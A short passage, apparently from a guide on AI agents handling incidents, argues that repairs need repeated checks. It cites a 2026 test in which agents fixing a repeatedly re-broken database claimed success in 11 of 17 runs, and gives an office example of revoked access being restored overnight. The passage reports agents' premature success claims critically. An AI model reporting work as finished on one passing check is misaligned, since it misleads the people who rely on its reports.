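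The repair needs the same check, possibly more than once. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to fix a database while a hidden process broke it again about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the problem, each time because a test had succeeded just before the fault returned. In an office, the hidden process might be a nightly job that copies permissions from an old list. If Maria is still on that list, she will regain access to the payroll folder by the next morning, however promptly the agent revoked it.
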